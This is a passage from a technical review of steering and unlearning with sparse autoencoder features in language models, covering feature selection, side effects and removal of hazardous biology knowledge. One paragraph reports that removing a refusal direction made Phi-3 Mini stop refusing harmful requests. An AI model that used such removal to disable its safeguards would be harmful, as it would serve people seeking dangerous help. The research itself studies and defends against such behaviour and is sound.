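The link between interpretability and steering may not disappear for the best features. Wang and colleagues correlated steering scores with the interpretability of the whole SAE, not of the selected features. An SAE with low average interpretability could still contain a few features that are both interpretable and effective for steering. Scores from smaller groups of features are also noisier, which would weaken the correlation even if the underlying relation stayed the same.

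### Input features and output features

Arad and colleagues instead attributed the poor AxBench results to steering with features that mainly detect words in the input. To identify these features, they multiplied each feature's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix and listed the 20 tokens with the highest resulting values. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list.

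The output score uses the same list but requires an intervention. The model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," while the experimenter strongly amplifies the feature. For the highest-ranked token from the list, with rank $r$, probability $p$ and vocabulary size $|V|$, they compute

$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}} .$$

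Any token with a substantial probability has a rank that is tiny compared with the vocabulary size, so the output score is close to the increase in the token's probability. If that probability rises from almost 0 to 0.8, the feature's score is about 0.8.

One feature at layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with it did not make the model write about anything primary. Very strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature seems to represent the word that has just appeared, which later layers use to predict what usually follows.

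Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in every layer of two Gemma-2 models. In the first half of the layers, features typically had high input scores and output scores near zero, and in the last third the pattern reversed. Few features scored high on both, and those that did also tended to promote words that follow the listed ones. For example, amplifying a feature for "contact" produced sentence fragments full of "lenses".

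The input score is a poor measure of meaning because it is high only if a feature promotes the same tokens that activate it. A feature that fires throughout legal arguments and promotes "court" could be perfectly disentangled and still have an input score near zero. The apparent trade-off between meaning and effect therefore shows only that features rarely promote the tokens that activate them.

Filtering out features with output scores below 0.01 removed about 60% of them. With no filter, a steered text of up to 20 tokens contained about 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the feature's list on average. With a very strict threshold of 0.9, it contained 1.1 to 1.4. Some improvement is almost guaranteed, because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of tokens. AxBench provides a more independent test:

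| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

On Gemma-2-9B, the strictest filter improved steering scores by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare their filtered scores with the 0.191 and 0.140 published by Wu and colleagues. Much of that difference existed before filtering.

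Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain why their unfiltered scores were higher. The order of averaging could be another reason. Jørgensen and Hansen describe AxBench as computing a harmonic mean for each response and then averaging over responses. Arad and colleagues averaged each rating over responses before taking the harmonic mean, which never gives a lower score and often gives a higher one. Suppose two fluent responses each get $F = 2$, but one includes the concept and ignores the instruction ($C = 2$, $I = 0$) while the other does the opposite. Each response has a harmonic mean of 0, so the first method gives 0. The second method averages the ratings to $C = 1$, $I = 1$ and $F = 2$, which gives a score of 1.2.

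When the filter removes a feature, it also removes that feature's concept from the test. LoRA's published scores of 0.602 and 0.580 cover all the concepts, including those on which the SAE might have failed. LoRA might also do better on just the concepts that remain after filtering. Knowing in advance that a feature won't work is useful to someone who needs to steer towards its concept, but they still have to find another feature.

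In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) accounted for this drawback by measuring steering scores against coverage, the share of concepts kept. They used an AI agent to write separate descriptions of what activates a feature and what amplifying it does to the output. Using both descriptions to help choose features scored 30.5% higher than the output-score filter and 23.2% higher than using no filter. These figures imply that the output-score filter did slightly worse than no filter on this measure.

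Among features for which both descriptions were reliable, 70.7% differed in meaning between what activated them and what they promoted. In one illustration, a feature fires on words about cats but promotes words such as "cute" and "lovely". A judge given an activation-based label would look for cats in the steered text, so the feature could get a low steering score even if it had one clear meaning and one consistent effect.

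### Choosing features with gradients

Gradients offer a way to estimate a feature's influence without amplifying every feature in turn. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, proposed GradSAE, which multiplies each feature's activation by the gradient of the model's answer with respect to that activation, then averages over the $N$ tokens of the prompt:

$$g_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f_j(\mathbf{x}_n)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial f_j(\mathbf{x}_n)} .$$

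Here $F$ is the model's score for the answer it originally gave. This is the estimate of an ablation's effect described earlier, up to sign and averaging.

Shu and colleagues tested GradSAE on questions about short passages that Gemma-2-9B could answer correctly. They ablated either the $K$ features with the highest scores or the $K$ most active features, and compared the damage. For steering, they used pairs of questions about the same passage. They removed the top features for the question in the prompt, inserted the top features and their values from the other question, and checked whether the model now answered the other question.

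| Features edited | Still correct after ablation: chosen by activation | Still correct: chosen by gradient | Answers the other question: chosen by activation | Answers the other question: chosen by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% | 4.2% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% | 4.6% | 8.0% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 39.5% | 2.2% | 4.8% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% | 1.0% | 3.6% |

Selecting features by gradient was much better than selecting them by activation at finding features whose removal makes the model answer incorrectly. Ablating ten gradient-selected features reduced accuracy more than ablating thirty of the most active features. Ablating the lowest-ranked features left at least 98% of answers correct, which shows that running the model on the SAE's reconstruction caused few of the errors.

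Selecting features by gradient also worked better for steering, but even the best setting redirected only 8% of answers. Producing a specific new answer requires replacing everything that distinguishes the two questions, which is harder than disrupting the original answer. Inserting more features did not help, which Shu and colleagues attribute to the growing damage to the reconstruction.

For steering, multiplying the gradient by the activation rules out inactive features that would steer well if amplified. GradSAE avoids this problem in the question test by taking the inserted features from a prompt where they are active. An experimenter without such a prompt would need to use the gradient along the decoder direction alone.

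Although gradients often fail to identify the feature that responds most to strong steering, Guo and colleagues found that they still predict the direction of the effect quite well. Among 756 feature-task pairs, the predicted sign was correct for 753 when the push was twice the feature's normal variation and for 712 when it was ten times as large. Gradients can thus rule out features that would push the model the wrong way, but finding the best feature requires steering.

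### Steering with several features

AxBench tests one feature at a time, but feature splitting can divide the useful direction among several features. A common solution is to score each feature by how much its activation differs between texts with and without the desired behaviour, then steer with the top $k$. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) tested four such scores on sentiment, detoxification and conflicts between sources of knowledge.

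Increasing $k$ from 100 to 1,500 usually helped at first, but the gains soon levelled off or reversed. The ranking was also unreliable. When the researchers kept the top 50 features and drew 50 more at random from ranks 50 to 150, some of the 32 sets steered better than the original top 100. Some low-ranked features had decoder directions very similar to a probe for the desired behaviour. Liu, Wang and Zou interpret these as pieces of split concepts that are less active on the test texts but still useful for steering.

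Their method adds features with decoder directions close to those of the top-ranked features, and weights each according to this similarity. Success rates rose in all 24 combinations of model, task and scoring method, but usually by only about one percentage point. The largest gain was 4.5 points, for removing toxic content from Llama-2-7B's output. Splitting therefore seems to cause some of the selection errors.

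The baseline, which adds the plain difference between average activations much like DiffMean in AxBench, did worse than all four SAE methods in five of the six combinations of model and task. On sentiment in Llama-2-7B, for example, it succeeded 45.0% of the time, compared with 45.1% to 65.6% for the SAE methods before the correction. In AxBench, the same kind of baseline beat single SAE features. The results may differ because the SAE methods here combine features, but the tasks also differ, since sentiment and toxicity are broader than the descriptions of individual features used in AxBench.

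### New labels for existing features

Jørgensen and Hansen returned to single features and changed the labels instead. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where people tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which the feature fires, and predicted that the post has a tag if this share exceeds a threshold. They compared these predictions with the actual tags, using a version of the F1 score that corrects for how common each tag is. They kept tags with at least 50 posts, discarded features with output scores below 0.001 and used the 50 best matches.

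They steered the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32, using SAEs with about 131,000 features and an L0 of about 10. Each feature had its own steering strength. For several forums, the average AxBench score about equaled the published LoRA score. Prompting still did better overall, but only slightly better on the concept rating alone. A random sample of features with their labels from Neuronpedia scored about as poorly as the features in the original benchmark.

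This shows that some SAE features can steer well, which the 2025 averages had obscured, but not that SAEs match LoRA on the same task. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen chose their concepts after seeing which tags the SAE's features matched best. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with the Neuronpedia labels, which suggests that the new concepts were easier. A LoRA trained on them would probably improve too. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their method on only one of the two layers, so tuning alone doesn't explain its success on the other. But they could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the published Llama Scope SAEs.

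Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference. This conflicts with the large role Arad and colleagues give it, at least for features that match human labels this closely. A high L0 did not hurt steering much either. This is compatible with the 90-SAE study, although Jørgensen and Hansen present it as a contrast. Wang and colleagues found that interpretability *predicts* steering best at low L0, which does not mean that SAEs need a low L0 to steer well.

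### Features, labels or selection

A feature's label can greatly affect the score even when the feature and the text stay the same. Steering with a feature labelled "equipment" made the model recommend shoes, and the judge gave the response 0 for the concept. If the label had been "shoes" and the judge had rated the concept 2, the same response would have scored 1.5 overall. The judge also makes mistakes. Steering with a "cavalry" feature made the model write about a horse, and steering with a "Spain" feature made it switch to Spanish, but the judge gave both responses 0 for the concept.

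Better labels explain only part of the improvement. The features Jørgensen and Hansen selected still steered better than randomly chosen features when tested with the original Neuronpedia labels, so their procedure must also have selected more effective features.

It did so mainly by looking at activations, which makes SAE-A's failure puzzling, because both methods look for features that detect a concept in labelled text. The most likely explanation is that SAE-A had to find a feature for every concept on a fixed list, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the best matches and drop the rest. An SAE may have excellent features for baseball and dinosaurs but none that can produce, say, a particular kind of phrase in technical documents. Jørgensen and Hansen also used SAEs from other layers, so the comparison is not exact.

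None of these studies compared a learned direction such as ReFT-r1 with the best steering feature in the whole SAE dictionary for the same concept. This test would be decisive if the feature were chosen on practice instructions and both were scored on new ones. If they scored about the same, the problem would be the labels and selection methods. A much better score for the learned direction would mean that the SAE had no suitable feature for any method to select.

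## What else changes when a concept is steered

A steered response can score well on all three AxBench ratings even if the edit also changed its tense, tone or factual accuracy. To see how much else an edit changes, experimenters have to steer one concept and measure several others.

### Four concepts in every sentence

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues used an artificial grammar to generate English sentences with four known properties: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The event was explained in the recent report" is a passive, past-tense, neutral news sentence. The four properties were unrelated by default, but the researchers could control how often two values, such as science and positive sentiment, occurred together.

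They trained several kinds of SAE on activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using about 382,000 of these sentences, and tested them on another 1,007. The kinds included ReLU SAEs, TopK SAEs, and the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE), which learns from the difference between two sentences' activations, so its features should correspond to what changed between the sentences.

The SAEs scored high on disentanglement and low on completeness, and most needed about ten features before a probe's performance levelled off. With ReLU SAEs, performance was still improving at 50 features. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering with a single feature might have too little effect on its own concept but would not affect the others.

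### Independence and selectivity

For each value of each concept, such as "past", the researchers steered with the feature whose activations correlated with it most strongly. They clamped this feature to five times its largest activation on the training sentences and restored the reconstruction error. A linear probe on the model's final layer then gave a score, in log-odds, for every value of every concept. Let $S_{ij}$ be the change in the score for value $j$ when the experimenter steers with the feature for value $i$. The two measures are

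$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_{j} |S_{ij}|}, \qquad\qquad \text{independence}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_{j} |S_{ji}|} .$$

Both sums exclude every value of $i$'s own concept because steering towards the past tense, for example, should also steer away from the present. Selectivity is high if a feature mostly affects its own concept, and independence is high if a concept responds mostly to its own feature.

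A small invented matrix shows how the two can differ:

| Feature steered | Change in "past" | Change in "passive" | Change in "positive" | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 6 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Passive | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Positive | −4 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| **Independence** | 1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | |

The past-tense feature has a selectivity of $6/(1+1) = 3$, the highest of the three. But past tense has an independence of only $6/(2+4) = 1$, the lowest, because steering the other two features also changes it.

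The next table gives the measured averages, with the best single result in brackets. The second column shows the correlation between science and positive sentiment in the sentences used to train the SAE.

| SAE | Correlation | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
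| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Steering raised the intended concept but also changed many others. On average, the unrelated changes combined were larger than the intended change in every row.

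The ratios make the features look worse than they are. The four concepts have eleven values between them, so each sum contains seven to nine unrelated changes. A feature that moved every value equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14. An average of 0.25 means the intended value moved about twice as much as a typical unrelated one, and 0.84 means roughly seven times as much. The same features would have had lower ratios if the researchers had labelled more concepts, so no fixed ratio marks a feature as "selective".

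Features that respond to a concept in the input often have little influence on the output, so the selection rule might have caused the poor results. To check this, Mueller and colleagues instead chose features using gradients of the probe's score. The effects became much larger, but selectivity and independence fell slightly. This is unsurprising, since the gradient rule does not account for effects on concepts other than the target.

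They conclude that scores based on activations do not predict how selectively a feature steers. The experiment firmly supports a narrower claim, that high disentanglement does not guarantee selectivity. All the SAEs scored near the top of the disentanglement scale, so there was little variation to compare with selectivity. The experiment also doesn't show a trade-off, because no features were made cleaner and then found to be less selective.

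The cause of the spread is also uncertain. A feature's decoder direction may contain a little of another concept, which would be a fault of the SAE. But the concepts may also be linked in the language model. Scientific prose is often in the passive, so steering a model towards science might also make it use the passive more, even if the edit were perfect. Correlations in the SAE's training sentences do not seem to be the main cause, since selectivity was higher at a correlation of 0.9 than at 0.1 in four of the six comparisons.

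This test is limited to four concepts and a narrow grammar. The SAEs in the steering table were trained only on the grammar's sentences, and the ReLU ones had roughly half of their features active at once, far more than an ordinary SAE. Clamping to five times the maximum activation is also a strong intervention. If effects grow in proportion to the clamping strength, the ratios would be the same at lower strengths, but the published selectivity scores cover only this strength.

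### Effects that add up can still spread

One possible explanation for the spread is that features interfere with each other. Mueller and colleagues tested this by steering with two features at once. If the features do not interact, the joint effect on any concept should equal the sum of their separate effects:

$$\Delta_k(i, j) = \Delta_k(i) + \Delta_k(j),$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the change in the score for value $k$. They call such features disjoint. Across strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum activation, the sums predicted the joint effects almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00 for every SAE.

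So the effects of two features can be independent of each other even when each feature changes several concepts. Suppose that effects add exactly in the invented matrix. Steering towards "past" and "positive" together then changes the past-tense score by $6 - 4 = 2$. Adding the separate effects predicts this change perfectly, but the sentiment feature has still cancelled two-thirds of the tense feature's effect on the score.

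The gradient approximation explains why the two properties come apart. For a modest push, steering by $\alpha\mathbf{d}_i + \beta\mathbf{d}_j$ changes the score $F_k$ by

$$\alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i^{\top}\nabla F_k + \beta\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\top}\nabla F_k .$$

This is a sum for any two directions, so even random directions would have additive effects if the layers between the edit and the probe behaved almost linearly. Additivity therefore depends more on those layers than on the features. Selectivity also requires $\mathbf{d}_i^{\top}\nabla F_k$ to be close to zero for every concept $k$ other than the intended one.

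Additivity is nearly guaranteed for the SSAEs because they work on the final layer, where the linear probe is also applied. The other SAEs work on a middle layer, so additivity is a real finding for them, and a slightly surprising one at such high steering strengths. $R^2$ tends to be high when the effects cover a wide range, as they would here, so it could be high even if there are sizeable errors for weak steering.

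### Off-target effects in chat models

Earlier experiments on models that people use had already found that steering a feature can change more than the intended concept. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes tests of 29 features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet, taken from an SAE with 34 million features. The researchers added each feature at strengths from −20 to 20 and measured the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For all 29 features, accuracy held up reasonably well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range.

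Side effects appeared even inside this range. Moving a feature for discussions of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. Steering a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while steering the immigration feature changed that share by only 3.9 points. Neither side effect was visible in the texts that activated the features. The abortion result may reflect an association in the model, since the two opinions often appear together in political writing.

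A broad effect can also be desirable. Amplifying a feature for "multiple perspectives" tended to lower bias in all nine categories tested, including a 17% drop for age, without reducing accuracy on the bias questions. The estimates were noisy, with ten samples per question, and steering also changed the model's interpretation of the question. In preliminary tests, written instructions had on-target and off-target effects similar to those of steering.

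In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) looked for a feature that would make a model safer. They collected the features that were active while Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, then clamped them one by one. The best feature increased refusals for many kinds of harmful request. The table shows its effects at two strengths on harmful and harmless prompts from the Wild Guard benchmark, on MMLU, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

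| Setting | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Written safety instruction | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Raising the steering strength from 10 to 12 increased refusals of harmful prompts by about five points, but lowered scores by 23 points on MMLU and 34 on GSM8K. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so at 12 the model had lost three-quarters of its margin over chance. The model answered more test questions wrongly rather than refusing them, and on MMLU it picked option C far too often. The researchers added the SAE's reconstruction error back in, so that error did not cause the drop.

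Steering refusal can make a model less accurate, and much of this damage probably comes from moving the activation vector so far, whatever the feature means. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that refusal may be deeply entangled with general ability. But in their own control, amplifying a feature for Western philosophy, which has no obvious connection with safety, could reduce accuracy even more than amplifying refusal. One philosophy-steered answer credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Steering refusal in Llama 3.1 8B raised refusals of harmful prompts from 60% to 80% but also lowered MMLU accuracy from 68% to 59%.

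The lost accuracy and the refusals of harmless prompts are different kinds of side effect. Goyal and Daumé separate three aspects of a steering method's specificity. General specificity means preserving fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means preserving behaviours closely related to the target. For instance, a method that makes a model less prone to refuse harmless requests should leave it refusing harmful ones. Robustness means preserving those related behaviours on unfamiliar inputs too. MMLU tests only general specificity, so steering a feature can preserve MMLU accuracy and still damage related behaviours.

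A single overall score can hide what else steering changes. According to *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, steering against social bias suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended. In fine-tuned models, it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, which the aggregate measures did not reveal.

### Side effects compared across hundreds of features

The 2024 experiments covered a handful of hand-picked features. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan measured 300 features in each of four models. For each feature, Duan added one unit of its decoder direction at the last token of many passages and recorded the change $\Delta_i$ in the logits of all tokens in passage $i$. Two scores summarise the results:

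$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\cos(\Delta_i, \bar{\Delta})\big|, \qquad \text{collateral} = \frac{\text{average number of later features changed by over } 0.05}{\text{average length of } \Delta_i} .$$

Stability is high if steering has much the same effect in every passage, apart from its sign. It measures for steering the context-dependence that Hoang and colleagues found in ablation. Collateral is the number of features in a later layer's SAE that change per unit of effect on the output. It is a rough measure because some of those features may be part of the intended effect. For example, steering towards dinosaurs should activate later dinosaur features.

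Duan then tried to predict both scores from properties that can be measured before steering, such as how crowded a feature's decoder direction is and how strongly the feature directly favours particular tokens. Duan used these predictions to choose a "clean" and a "messy" group of new features with similar expected effect sizes, and steered with both on new passages.

| Model | Stability, clean group | Stability, messy group | Collateral, clean group | Collateral, messy group |
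|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.61 | 0.54 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

Selection improved both scores in GPT-2, only stability in Pythia, and only collateral in Gemma and Llama. The other differences could be due to chance. The largest reduction in collateral, about a quarter, was in Llama. Comparisons between models are less informative than comparisons within a model, because activation vectors differ in length, so a push of one unit is relatively stronger in some models than in others.

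Side effects therefore vary between features in a partly predictable way, but the best predictor differed across models. Duan also did not score how clear each feature's meaning was, so "clean" here refers to the predicted effect, not to disentanglement.

In GPT-2, the clean group kept its advantage in stability at steering strengths of 0.5, 1 and 2, but its advantage in collateral effects faded at 2.

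Crowding was the best single predictor in GPT-2, where features with many close neighbours changed a larger number of later features (a rank correlation of 0.47). *Look Before You Steer* reports that crowded features are also easier to steer with. At layer 20, they tended to need a smaller push to raise a chat model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. The rank correlation between crowding and the smallest push needed was −0.29 in Gemma-2-2B and −0.55 in Gemma-2-9B. The two results suggest that the features that are easiest to steer with may also be the least selective. This is a conjecture, because the results come from different models and nobody appears to have measured both properties on the same features.

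The smallest effective push also doesn't reflect how often steering breaks the model's output. Before computing refusal rates, the researchers discarded responses that were very short, repetitive or incoherent. This removed about 24% of the results at layer 20, so a feature could count as easy to steer with even if it often produced such responses.

### One feature or a weighted group

If a concept has ten features, steering with one of them uses only part of what the SAE has learned about the concept. Steering with several together could have a stronger effect. It could also be more selective, because the features share their effect on the concept, while their side effects may differ and partly cancel.

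Additivity makes it possible to plan such a cancellation. In the invented matrix, take the past-tense feature at full strength, subtract half of the passive feature and add half of the positive one. The changes are

$$\text{past: } 6 - 1 - 2 = 3, \qquad \text{passive: } 1 - 2 + 1 = 0, \qquad \text{positive: } -1 - 0.5 + 1.5 = 0 .$$

The combination changes only the tense, but the effect is half as large as the original. It can cancel only side effects that someone has measured, and only if the matrix is accurate.

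In real models, a steering vector calculated to change only the target feature can work less well than one from a simpler method. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) fits a linear function, $\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{x}M + \mathbf{b}$, to predict how a steering vector $\mathbf{x}$ will change the SAE's features. The pseudoinverse of $M$ then gives the vector that should change the target feature alone. The simpler method takes the column of $M$ for the target feature and subtracts a correction for $\mathbf{b}$. It scored higher than the pseudoinverse on all nine steering goals, including "London" (0.54 versus 0.07) and "French" (0.32 versus 0.19). Inverting an estimated matrix tends to magnify its errors, which may be why the pseudoinverse did worse.

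Experiments with larger groups of features provide stronger evidence about success rates than about side effects. Liu, Wang and Zou also reported a measure of fluency based on word sequences. Adding neighbouring features helped most with removing toxic content in Llama-2-7B, where it left fluency at about 3.8. When they steered sentiment in the same model, fluency fell from 4.43 to between 3.98 and 4.26, depending on how they chose the features. The feature set with the highest success rate also had the highest fluency, so a stronger effect did not always mean worse text. But fluency is a weak test of selectivity, and because each group had 100 or more features, these experiments provide little evidence about how a group compares with a single feature.

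Steering strength needs tuning for groups of features, just as it does for single features. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026), the researchers steered with ten features in Gemma-2-9B and fifteen in Llama-3-8B. As they increased the strength, success rose to a single peak and then fell. In some settings they did not use the most successful strength, because it did worse in their checks for side effects.

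Another approach starts from a direction already known to control a behaviour and rebuilds it from a few SAE features. The forum post *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* describes this for Phi-3 Mini. Removing the original direction from the model's activations made it stop refusing harmful requests. A version built from two features, one of which responds to apologies, worked at least as well, and four features gave the best overall result without lowering MMLU accuracy. The researchers warn that the result may not be robust, since it rests on 100 test prompts and worsens with more or fewer features. Three features only weakly reproduced a direction for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. In two Gemma models, no small group of features reproduced the sycophancy direction at all.

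A more recent forum experiment varied the size of the group more widely. It used a small Gemma 4 model fine-tuned to express personality traits, and a direction that made the model's answers more neurotic. Steering along the full direction raised judged neuroticism with a slope of 1.27. Versions built from the direction's 8, 32 and 128 largest SAE components gave slopes of 0.88, 2.08 and 1.09. This is a single informal result for one trait in one model, and the uncertainty is large, with an interval of 0.77 to 1.76 for the full direction. The drop from 32 to 128 components resembles the levelling-off that Liu, Wang and Zou found in larger groups, where weakly related features eventually did more harm than good.

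Some concepts may not need a group of features. Jørgensen and Hansen came close to the published LoRA scores with single features, after trying 20 strengths for each. A fair comparison with a group would change the same concept by the same amount. Adding $m$ perpendicular directions, each at strength $\alpha$, moves the activation $\sqrt{m}$ times as far as adding one, so without an adjustment a group can look more effective, or more harmful, for that reason alone.

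## Unlearning and concept removal

In unlearning, researchers try to suppress a whole body of knowledge in a model. This demands more of SAE features than steering towards a single topic does, because the chosen features have to cover the knowledge wherever the model uses it, and editing them has to leave the model's other abilities intact.

### Clamping features to negative values

The first test came from Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*. Their method has three steps:

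1. Run the model on text about the knowledge to forget and on ordinary encyclopedia text, and record how often each feature fires on each.
2. Discard features that fire on more than about 1% of the ordinary tokens. Rank the rest by how often they fire on the text to forget, and keep the top few.
3. Whenever one of these features fires, clamp it to a fixed negative value $-c$.

Unlike ordinary clamping, this edit does nothing where the feature is silent.

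Farrell and colleagues used the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options. For Gemma-2B, an early Google model, this left 172 of 1,273 questions.

One feature in this model fires on text about evolution, natural selection and adaptation, with activations of up to 10.9. On a question about a related topic, setting the feature to zero left the probability of the right answer above 99%. The probability began to fall when the feature was clamped to between −10 and −15. By about −20, the model gave a wrong answer with over 99% probability. Accuracy on unrelated questions did not drop even at −30.

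Zeroing therefore removed everything the feature contributed without affecting the answer. The experiments do not show why, but other features may have carried the same information, or the SAE may have missed part of it. The clamp that worked pushed the activation far below zero, the value at which the feature is absent, so it resembles steering away from a concept more than removing it. The model then chose one wrong answer with confidence rather than becoming unsure. Across all 24 orderings of this question's answer choices, the edit made 19 answers wrong and left 5 right, about as many as guessing would get right. For other features and questions, the number of wrong answers ranged from 2 to 24.

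A single feature affects only some of the biology questions, so Farrell and colleagues also clamped 10, 20 or 50 features at once in Gemma-2-2B. Ten worked best, because larger sets did more damage to the model's predictions on web text. They compared clamping with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which fine-tunes the model's weights. RMU pushes activations on the text to forget towards a random direction and keeps activations on other text close to their original values. Both methods could suppress a similar share of the biology questions. SAE clamping caused more errors than RMU on unrelated questions but did less damage to predictions on web text.

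Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the decoder directions mattered. They used the chosen features to determine when to intervene, but pushed the activation along the decoder directions of random features. In Gemma-2-2B, this suppressed far less of the target knowledge and did more damage. In Gemma-2B, the random directions worked about as well as the real ones, so the features seem to have been useful there mainly as detectors of biology text.

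If features are mainly detectors, false positives are harmful because every detection triggers a large intervention. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) therefore raises the activation a feature must reach before it is clamped. It reports less damage to other knowledge than earlier SAE methods and results comparable to those of RMU.

### Deciding when to intervene

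In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) judged whole passages instead of single tokens. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, also selects features differently. It computes each feature's mean squared activation on the text to forget and divides it by the same measure on ordinary text. Among the features with roughly the top 5% of ratios, it selects those with the largest mean squared activations on the text to forget, usually 10 to 20 features.

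The reason for squaring comes from a simplified model of ablation. Suppose that each unit of feature $j$ shifts the output by the same vector $\mathbf{u}_j$ in every context, and that the output has Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The average effect of zeroing the feature on a dataset $D$, measured as a divergence between output distributions, is then

$$\text{influence}_D(j) = \frac{\|\mathbf{u}_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\; \mathbb{E}_D\big[f_j(\mathbf{x})^2\big] .$$

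$\|\mathbf{u}_j\|^2$ differs between features and cannot be computed from activations alone, but it cancels when we divide a feature's influence on the text to forget by its influence on ordinary text. Under these assumptions, the ratio measures how selective an ablation would be, but not how strong. It is doubtful that $\mathbf{u}_j$ is constant, since Hoang and colleagues found that very few features have the same effect in every context.

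To decide whether to intervene, the method calculates the share of a passage's tokens on which at least one selected feature fires:

$$\rho(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\text{tokens where any selected feature fires}}{\text{all tokens}} .$$

It then compares this share with a threshold that about 95% of ordinary passages stay below. If the share exceeds the threshold, the guardrail clamps all the selected features to $-c$ on every token; otherwise it changes nothing. Suppose the threshold is 10%. A 40-token history question with one token that activates a biology feature has a share of 2.5%, so the model processes it normally, whereas Farrell and colleagues' method would have clamped the feature at that token. A biology question of the same length with 12 such tokens has a share of 30%, so the guardrail clamps the features on all 40 tokens.

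Muhamed and colleagues compared methods on Gemma-2-2B, again using only questions that the unedited model answered correctly in every ordering. For each method, the table shows the setting that suppressed the most biology answers while keeping at least 99% of accuracy on unrelated questions.

| Method | Accuracy on questions to forget | Accuracy on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 100% | 100% |
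| Clamping by Farrell and colleagues | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| Dynamic guardrails | 29.6% | 99.3% |

Random guessing scores 25%, so the guardrails removed nearly all of the measurable knowledge. Part of the gain came from the new rule for selecting features. With token-by-token clamping at the same strengths, the features it chose lowered biology accuracy by 8% more on average than those chosen by firing frequency. Strong clamping suppressed the answers with or without the passage-level decision, but without that decision the model also lost accuracy on unrelated questions.

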